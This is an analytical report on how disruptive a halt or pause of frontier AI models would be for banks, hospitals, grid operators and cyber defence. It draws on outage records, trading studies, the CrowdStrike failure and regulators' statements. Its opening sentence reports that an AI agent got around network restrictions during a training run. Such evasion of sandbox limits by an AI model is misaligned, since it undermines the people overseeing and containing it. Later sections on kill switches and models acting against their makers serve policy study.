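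OpenAI announced a broader pause later in September, after an agent got around network restrictions during a training run. The pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for the company's most capable models. The Associated Press and other news organisations described it as a pause in training, and there are no prominent reports of customers losing a service. Taken literally, though, the wording might also include paying customers' agents, because they use inference with tools.

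Customers did lose an upgrade. Reuters reported at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. A hospital can't depend on a model it has never had, but a security team might have put off buying something else because it expected a better model soon.

These pauses support the earlier reasoning that a training pause disrupts nothing on the first day. They were far too short to test for the slower damage from leaving models without updates.

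### Accidental outages

Hosted models fail by accident far more often than governments withdraw them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to 12 October 2026, based largely on providers' own status pages. It lists 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and one day across 17 foundation model developers. These disruptions totalled 2,586.5 hours, an average of just over three and a half hours each, and took up about 1 per cent of the period for the average developer.

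The table draws on two incident reports from OpenAI, including *Increased errors in the API*, and one from Anthropic, *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). Details of two other Anthropic incidents come from VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* and from Pingoru (2026), which both relay Anthropic's notices.

| Date | Provider | Duration | What failed |
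|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | OpenAI | 15 hours 24 minutes | At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests |
| 24 June 2025 | OpenAI | 13 minutes | Most requests to the API's chat service |
| 5 June 2026 | Anthropic | 3 hours 19 minutes | Some requests to several Claude models |
| 17 July 2026 | Anthropic | 1 hour 11 minutes | Selecting Fable 5 |
| 21 July 2026 | Anthropic | 48 minutes | Some requests to Fable 5 |

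The longest of these began when a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. The company had no emergency tool for reconnecting them quickly, which prolonged the recovery. The outage was worst between 10 am and 4 pm in London, so it affected British offices for most of a working day. The July fault with selecting Fable 5 occurred because Anthropic's system was wrongly demanding usage credits.

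Most requests succeeded even during the worst hours of the June 2025 outage, so software that retried after a failure could often get an answer. If a quarter of requests fail at random, only about 1.6 per cent fail three times in a row. The actual figure was probably higher because failures tend to cluster, but a clerk who needs one paragraph from a model can usually wait and retry. An agent that makes many requests in a row is more vulnerable. At the same failure rate, only about 0.3 per cent of 20-request tasks would finish without retries.

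Outages also differ from withdrawals because customers expect the model to return. During an outage, a hospital may reasonably leave its billing letters until the afternoon and never use its fallback plan. If the model were withdrawn with no end date, the hospital would have to decide whether to wait, switch models or reassign staff. Coping with hundreds of short outages is therefore limited evidence that an organisation could cope with a long halt. It is better evidence for tasks that can't wait, since a three-hour outage is long enough to interrupt them.

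Incident reports give error rates but don't describe what happened to customers' own services. Most measurements of the effects of outages come from financial markets, where researchers can compare trading before, during and after an outage.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT usually fails for reasons unrelated to the companies whose shares people trade, so an outage works somewhat like an experiment. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article from the university where two of the three work, that they studied eight major outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 per cent below its average during the outages.

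The fall was larger for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, when traders would have had most to read. It was also larger for companies in which "transient" institutional investors, meaning funds that trade frequently, held more of the shares. Short-run price impact (how far a trade moves the price) and the variance of returns (how much they fluctuate) fell as well. Cheng and colleagues interpret both as signs that fewer people were trading on new information.

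An earlier draft also reported narrower bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers will accept. Dealers usually widen the spread when they fear that the other party knows more than they do, so a narrower spread fits the same explanation. This result isn't in the published paper's abstract, so it deserves less weight than the others.

Ordinary investors seem to have reacted similarly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute periods and found that their trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower during ChatGPT outages. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and outages shorter than half an hour.

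These studies are good early evidence that some investors used ChatGPT in their work, but not that the stock market depended on it. The exchange stayed open and about 94 per cent of the usual trading went ahead. Eight outages are a small sample, from a time when ChatGPT had few serious rivals. Traders now have more alternatives, but also more tools built on language models, so the effect today could be smaller or larger. Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's outage shutting down the market are unwarranted because large institutions use several competing tools. Having several tools would offer less protection if they were all unavailable at once.

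After an order from the Italian data protection authority in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, longer than any of these outages lasted. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same Italian company. Bid-ask spreads widened, particularly for companies that few analysts or institutional investors followed.

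Spreads widened during the ban, whereas the draft of the outage study found that they narrowed during outages. The length of the interruption may explain the difference. During an outage of a few hours, some well-informed traders may stay out of the market, which makes dealers feel safer. Over a four-week ban, analysts publish less, so everyone still trading has less information. If this explanation is right, researchers can't estimate the effects of a long halt by scaling up those of a short one, and may even get the direction wrong. But the markets and companies also differed, so other explanations are possible.

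### Building software and running it

With the registry, Wu could also separate the loss of AI for writing software from the loss of AI for running it. Wu studied people who operate automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI coding services, about a third fewer operators than usual released new trading programs. The number was still about a third below usual two days later, and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running made arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences, at the usual rate.

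This is mostly because a winning program has to send its trade within milliseconds, while a hosted language model can take several seconds to answer. Operators therefore use AI to write and test programs in advance. This supports the earlier point that a bank's payment software would keep running if its engineers lost their coding tools, but the evidence comes from cryptocurrency traders, who can postpone a new program by two days without harming anyone. Wu also can't see which AI service each operator uses or whether some switched to another during an outage.

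In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cited by Wu, customer support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept most of their gains in speed when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. This differs from the Polish doctors' results, and the type of help may explain part of the difference. People can learn from reading an assistant's suggested answers, but reviewers learn nothing about fraud alerts that software closes by itself.

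### A software fault that did stop services

None of these interruptions caused disruption comparable to that from a faulty update that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had already crashed 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time.

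Researchers at the University of California San Diego (Tully and colleagues, 2025) checked which internet-connected services at 2,232 American hospitals stopped responding during the CrowdStrike outage. They found signs of disruption at 759 of the hospitals, or 34 per cent. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly supported patient care, including portals for viewing patients' records. CrowdStrike rejected the study, partly because the researchers hadn't confirmed that the affected hospitals used its software. A separate failure in Microsoft's cloud at about the same time could also have caused some of the disruption.

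In England, the CrowdStrike fault disrupted most family doctors' practices because it affected EMIS, a widely used system for appointments and patient records. It also disrupted some banks, including Capitec, which reported problems across South Africa. A practice could lose the day's appointments even if its manager had never heard of CrowdStrike. Withdrawing a language model could similarly disrupt organisations that don't know their suppliers' software relies on it.

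A model halt would affect customers quite differently from the CrowdStrike outage, though. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside the operating system, so its failure took down whole computers, including systems on them that didn't need CrowdStrike to work. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, customers' computers kept working and only requests to the model failed.

A withdrawal could be worse than the CrowdStrike failure in one respect, because only the provider can restore a hosted model. In that failure, hospitals could repair their own machines, and an organisation with more technicians could recover sooner. But once the provider restores a model, it can return for everyone almost at once, without anyone visiting each computer.

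The two kinds of failure also leave different evidence. The San Diego researchers could detect from outside that a records portal had stopped responding, but their method wouldn't reveal doctors staying late to type their own notes. If hospitals lost every hosted language model for a month, their public-facing systems might look normal while unfinished paperwork piled up. To measure the effect, hospitals would have to compare staff hours, waiting times and unbilled treatments with those of an ordinary month.

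## Which uses would make a halt disruptive

A month without language models might show up in hospitals mostly as overtime and late bills. Many people nevertheless expect dependence on AI to make frontier models hard to halt. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Essential services use frontier models.
2. They use them for work that is critical to the service.
3. No fallback would work in the time available.
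4. The proposed halt would take those models away.
5. The disruption would deter governments from ordering the halt, or make them reverse it.

The first four conditions have to be true of the same use. Fraud scoring is critical to card payments, but frontier models rarely do it. AI scribes often run on hosted language models, but doctors can type their own notes if the scribes stop working. A country could have many uses like these two and still have none that would make a halt dangerous.

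### Who makes the argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, predicts that companies will need more and more AI to keep up with competitors, and that people will lose the skills to take over again. As a result, it argues, "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". The paper also expects armed forces without AI to be outmatched, which would give governments a reason to keep it even if hospitals and banks could manage without it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that if AI becomes part of power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down may bring "civilizational-disrupting costs". Both papers describe a possible future, and neither claims to have measured how much these services depend on AI today.

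Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how such dependence could develop. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that let AI decide, so even cautious managers end up delegating. Their main concern is that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, and they don't directly argue that this would prevent a halt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A halt would break that assumption, so these scenarios are better evidence of what could happen without a halt than of how hard one would be to carry out.

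Advocates for and against a pause both appeal to AI's future value. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues for pausing soon, because human-level AI would be so valuable that few people would want to stop. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues against pausing, and compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. But hardly anyone had electric light in 1880, so a pause would have interrupted almost nothing. The loss would have been the growth that electricity later made possible. That may be a good objection to a pause, but it has little bearing on whether hospitals could cope if AI were halted.

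In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts part of the argument. He lists dependence among the ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and considers it difficult, though not almost impossible, to reverse. But he expects the downsides of restraint to be smaller than the risks of continuing. He also wants a halt to leave existing models running.

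### Critical work and hidden models

Most of the AI that acts within seconds in banks, control rooms and hospital wards is predictive, so the first two premises are rarely true together. The AI Consortium's February 2026 minutes, published by the Bank of England, are consistent with this for finance. Members suggested that firms mostly use AI for lower-risk, lower-return work but may move to riskier uses over time.

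Suppliers may have put frontier models into critical products without telling their customers. The consortium is working on ways to make AI supply chains more transparent, which suggests that its members don't yet know everywhere these models are used. Hidden language models are probably most common in software that handles documents, searches records or writes messages, but some of that work is critical, such as repairing rejected payments.

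Another reply is that AI can be essential even if it only advises people, as with the money-laundering analysts described earlier. Whether such a service could cope without the AI depends on how many people are available to do the work.

### Whether a fallback would work in time

Organisations have some control over how disruptive a halt would be. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that dependence on AI can make a shutdown impractical even when it is technically possible, but that tested fallbacks and retained expertise reduce the disruption.

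Fallbacks can also disappear before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and workers stop learning it. A hospital that plans to automate its medical coding in 2028 might stop hiring trainee coders in 2026. A survey of its current AI use would show no dependence, but the hospital would already be losing the people it would need in a halt.

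How hard it is to replace a lost model depends on what else the organisation has to replace. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) attributes switching costs and deep integration mainly to applications rather than to the models underneath. This supports the earlier point that a hospital's record vendor could switch to another model fairly easily. If all hosted models disappear, though, deep integration makes the disruption worse, because the hospital may have removed the older steps that the application replaced.

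Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, mentioned two stronger fallbacks in a July letter to the chair of the Treasury Committee: a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls a system from scratch in an isolated environment, and a "stand-in facility", which delivers a minimum level of service. The Bank is considering whether to expect such options for systems that support the most critical financial services. Bailey had cyberattacks in mind, but a stand-in payment system would also help in an AI halt, as long as it didn't use the same hosted model as the main system.

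### What a halt would take away

Barnett's reply works well for a training pause, which removes no released model, but only if governments act before someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. He would let existing models run because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous, and his definition includes models that could substantially help to build dangerous successors. The draft treaty has the same limit, because restricting training is no longer enough once such a model exists. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model may take only a few, and nobody can yet prove to a rival country that no copies remain.

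*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a "Last-minute Wake-up", in which leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. They might then permit some verified uses or switch chips off completely. By then, hospitals would also have had more time to lose their non-AI fallbacks. A late halt is therefore more likely than an early one to remove models from essential services, and those services would have more trouble working without them.

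Even a halt aimed only at training could interrupt services under the draft treaty's power-off rule if inspectors couldn't tell training from ordinary use. Barnett and colleagues judged that the technology for monitoring through features built into chips wasn't ready and lacked even working prototypes. They rated controls on whole data centres as ready, including kill switches and methods for classifying a data centre's work from outside.

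Governments could prepare several levels of restriction in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. The switch could have levels for halts of different lengths and for different activities, so that a government could stop autonomous agents without also stopping the AI tools that draft clinical visit notes.

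### Exemptions and phased withdrawal

Governments could also exempt essential services, as the United States eventually did for some users of Mythos 5. To do this quickly, they would need a register of critical uses and the models they depend on. Otherwise, officials would have to judge thousands of applications for exemption during the halt, and organisations that didn't know which models their suppliers used wouldn't apply.

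An exemption weakens the halt because the provider has to keep the model running. Attackers could steal an exempt user's account, and organisations would have less reason to maintain their own fallbacks. How much this matters depends on the reason for the halt. If governments are worried about criminals using the model, limiting it to a hundred vetted organisations removes much of the danger. But a grid operator's computers are among the worst places to leave a model that governments fear might act against its makers' intentions.

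Many exempt services wouldn't need the dangerous model. An older model can probably write adequate visit notes, so governments could allow hospitals to use one from an approved list. Barnett mentions verifying that chips run only approved models as one way of monitoring permitted use. But the newest models may be the only ones that can find some obscure software flaws.

A phased withdrawal would give everyone time to prepare. Governments could remove the model from office work first and from critical operations last. Providers could begin with planned interruptions of an hour, then a day. Software companies sometimes do this before retiring an interface, to find out which customers still use it. With AI, the interruptions would also reveal models that operators didn't know they relied on, while the provider could still restore service. But a phased withdrawal would be too slow if the model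 might do serious harm within days, and the warning would give criminals time to exploit the model before they lost access.

### Whether disruption would stop governments

Disruption deters a government from halting AI models only if the government expects the disruption and considers it worse than the danger. The June order against Anthropic's models shows that a government can act within hours, but it provides little evidence about a highly disruptive halt, because customers could cope with the loss fairly easily.

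A more expensive example is from April 2010, when European authorities closed much of the continent's airspace because volcanic ash can damage aircraft engines, stranding millions of travellers. They reopened most of it within about a week, after regulators agreed that aircraft could safely fly through low concentrations of ash. The authorities closed the airspace despite the cost, but the cost probably shortened the closure. Governments might likewise be willing to start a long AI halt but come under growing pressure to end it.

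Some of the pressure against a halt would be unrelated to essential services. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. Barnett adds that investors have spent heavily on the assumption that AI will keep improving. These investors might oppose a training pause even if every hospital's tools kept working. If governments gave in to them, that wouldn't show that hospitals depended on frontier AI.

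Regulators may also hesitate to halt the systems they know best. Members of the AI Consortium worried that a kill switch for an AI system could also impede payments across the financial system. A government that had seen banks practise operating without the AI would have less reason to worry about this.

### Nine uses compared

The table applies the test to nine uses. The times until harm, the halts and the strength of the evidence are judgements based on the earlier sections. Time until harm means how long the service could go without the tool, whatever caused the loss. A halt counts as interrupting a use even if the interruption lasts only until someone has tested another model. "None" means the use would normally continue through all five kinds of halt.

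| Use | Usual model | Fallback | Time until harm | Least far-reaching halt that interrupts it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scoring | Predictive | Fixed rules; holding payments | Minutes to hours | None | Moderate: banks rarely publish tests of losing it |
| Bank customer service | Hosted language model | Call-centre staff; urgent calls only | Hours for stolen cards, days for most questions | Withdrawal of one model | Weak: surveys count tools, not calls |
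| Software maintenance | Hosted language model | Engineers working more slowly; another model | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks | Shutdown of all hosted models | Weak: one study of cryptocurrency traders |
| Cyber defence | Frontier model for finding flaws; often predictive for spotting attacks | Specialists; an older or local model | Hours during an attack, otherwise weeks | Withdrawal of one model | Weak: mostly firms' own accounts |
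| Demand forecasting | Predictive | A second forecast; larger reserves | Hours to a day | None | Moderate: operators describe their models |
| Control-room alarm triage | Language model, mostly in trials | Preset priorities and existing displays | None now; minutes in a storm if operators came to rely on it | Withdrawal of one model, if hosted | Moderate on the trials; almost none on reliance |
| Patient-deterioration scores | Predictive | Nurses' observations; a score on paper | Hours, for patients whom staff miss | None | Fairly strong on use, mixed on benefit |
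| Image triage | Predictive | Reading by urgency and time of arrival | Minutes to hours in a long queue | None | Moderate: wide use, little on losing it |
| Visit notes | Hosted language model | Typing, dictation or human scribes | Days; sooner if doctors forget orders | Withdrawal of one model | Moderate on use; no study of a long loss |

Four of the nine uses would normally keep working through every halt, although a particular product might not if it contains a hidden language model. Control rooms don't yet seem to rely on AI to triage alarms. Bank customers would notice the loss of chatbots almost immediately, and doctors would notice the loss of AI-written visit notes just as quickly. People know how to do both jobs, but finding enough of them would be difficult.

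Judging uses one at a time can underestimate the total disruption. Banks and hospitals might look for temporary staff in the same week. A hospital might send authorisation requests late to an insurer that was slow to answer because it had lost its own tools. Bailey points out that finance also depends on energy and telecommunications. Even if no single use were critical, slower work in many places could put pressure on a government to end the halt.

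### Software maintenance

Banks, grid operators and hospitals use AI for very different tasks, but all of them run software that needs maintenance. Much of that software comes from outside suppliers, so a hospital that uses no AI coding tools could still wait longer for software fixes if a halt took those tools away from its suppliers' engineers.

Halting frontier models would do harm by delaying urgent software repairs, particularly if an agent had written the code and nobody had read it closely. When a payment system fails, engineers may have only hours to find the cause. They usually have days or weeks to fix a security flaw, depending on whether attackers know about it. New features can often wait for months.

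Security repairs have increased. In *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) count about 10 newly published software vulnerabilities rated "critical" a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the vulnerability count also reflects growth in the software industry and in security research.

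Bailey warns that so many repairs could threaten the financial system even without an attack, because each rushed patch might cause an outage. Firms may use AI to handle the extra work and then find AI harder to give up.

A halt would slow both the discovery and the repair of security flaws, so its effect is hard to predict. Suppose a software supplier learns of 60 flaws a month and fixes them all with AI, but could fix only 25 without it. If it still learned of 60 a month during a two-month halt, 70 would be left unrepaired. If AI had been finding half of them, it would learn of only 30 a month, and the backlog would be 10. But another 60 flaws would remain undiscovered, and attackers might find them.

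This delay may affect grid control systems less than it affects banks. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "patch lag" in critical infrastructure, where operators leave software unpatched for years or decades. Some systems can't stop for an update, and others depend on old software or on a company that has closed. If a utility installs patches once a year, a one-month delay at its supplier may make no difference, although patching so slowly also gives attackers more time.

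Small suppliers are a more likely weak point. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some third parties have fewer engineers than the large firms they serve. A big bank could move hundreds of engineers to urgent repairs, but a twelve-person company that writes software for forty banks could not. Its best fallback might be an open-weight coding model on its own computer, especially if its engineers had already used the model for real repairs.

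### Attackers who keep models that defenders lose

A sudden shutdown of hosted models seems most likely to be dangerous in cyber defence. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cheaper tools for finding weaknesses can help attackers more than defenders, even if both adopt them equally fast, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to protect every system all the time.

They estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. This would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with several other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper ones such as DeepSeek's. These figures don't show how often the cheaper models succeed. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so criminals with a copy could keep using it after every hosted model shut down.

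In a halt, a bank that had an open-weight model ready and was allowed to run it would mainly lose the extra capability of the best hosted model. Bailey wrote in July that access to the most powerful cyber models was limited to trusted partners, who seemed to be using them mostly for defence. Withdrawing such a restricted model would deprive defenders of an advantage without affecting most attackers, whereas attackers could also lose a tool if the model were one that anyone could buy.

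How soon the loss mattered would also depend on what the defenders used the model for. They usually search for flaws in isolated test environments, so losing the model wouldn't interrupt live payments. Firms already find flaws faster than they fix them, according to the FCA's review of their experience, so a bank could use a short halt to catch up on repairs. But the bank would still miss new flaws, including "chains" of minor weaknesses that an attacker could combine to cause serious damage.

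Responding to an attack in progress is more urgent. In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks. This is sensible advice, but it encourages firms to build defences that people are too slow to replace. Many tools that detect attacks use predictive models and would keep working during a halt. A firm that used a hosted frontier model to decide which computers to disconnect would need another automatic method, such as fixed rules that isolate any machine behaving suspiciously.

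A training pause could help defenders. Bailey thinks the balance depends on how quickly firms improve their processes, how the technology develops, and how soon malicious users get access to frontier models. A pause would slow the technology and give firms time to improve. Aldasoro and colleagues say the rate of security fixes may stay high or fall as developers work through the flaws AI has found, depending partly on what new models can find. If no better models appeared, defenders might eventually fix most of the flaws that current models can detect.

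This benefit would shrink if other countries kept training. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Unless the pause also covered open-weight models, attackers could keep gaining access to existing capabilities as those models improved.

Aldasoro and colleagues already want defenders to receive new models before attackers do. If governments had to withdraw models, they could apply the same idea and let defenders keep them longest. However, a government might order the halt because a model was too good at hacking. If the government feared that the model would attack on its own, it would have little reason to leave the model running with access to banks' source code. It would then have to accept weaker defences for a time, but could reduce the harm by preparing local models and extra security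 staff in advance.

### Questions that would settle the uncertain cells

Most of the uncertainty in the table concerns a few facts that organisations could report:

- Which hosted models does each critical operation use, including through suppliers, and who could switch them off?
- When did staff last do the work without the model, and what share of a normal day's cases did they finish?
- How long could the operation continue at that reduced rate before someone came to harm or the organisation exceeded its impact tolerance?
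- How long do urgent software repairs and responses to attacks take with the current model, with an older or open-weight one, and with none?

Answering the first question would reveal hidden models and show which kinds of halt matter for each use. Answers to the second and third would replace guesses about chatbots and visit notes with measured workloads and time limits, and would show whether control rooms have begun to rely on alarm assistants. Software suppliers and security teams could answer the fourth by timing the same repairs and practice attacks under each condition and counting how many known flaws each method missed.

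The FCA's review offers a useful starting point by suggesting that firms ask themselves where validation, patch testing and repairs are likely to get stuck, and whether they have asked key suppliers how they are preparing for AI-driven discovery of flaws. Firms don't have to send their answers to anyone, and the questions don't cover times or quantities. A regulator could ask firms to submit their answers and to include times and quantities.

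A survey could be useful without reaching every organisation. Ten firms hold most of the high-materiality AI systems reported in the British survey, and one vendor supplies the records system for more than two fifths of American acute care hospitals. Questioning those firms, the main record vendors and the companies that write control-room software would cover a large part of all three sectors. Regulators could publish the totals but would have to keep individual answers confidential, because a list of services that fail without AI would help attackers.
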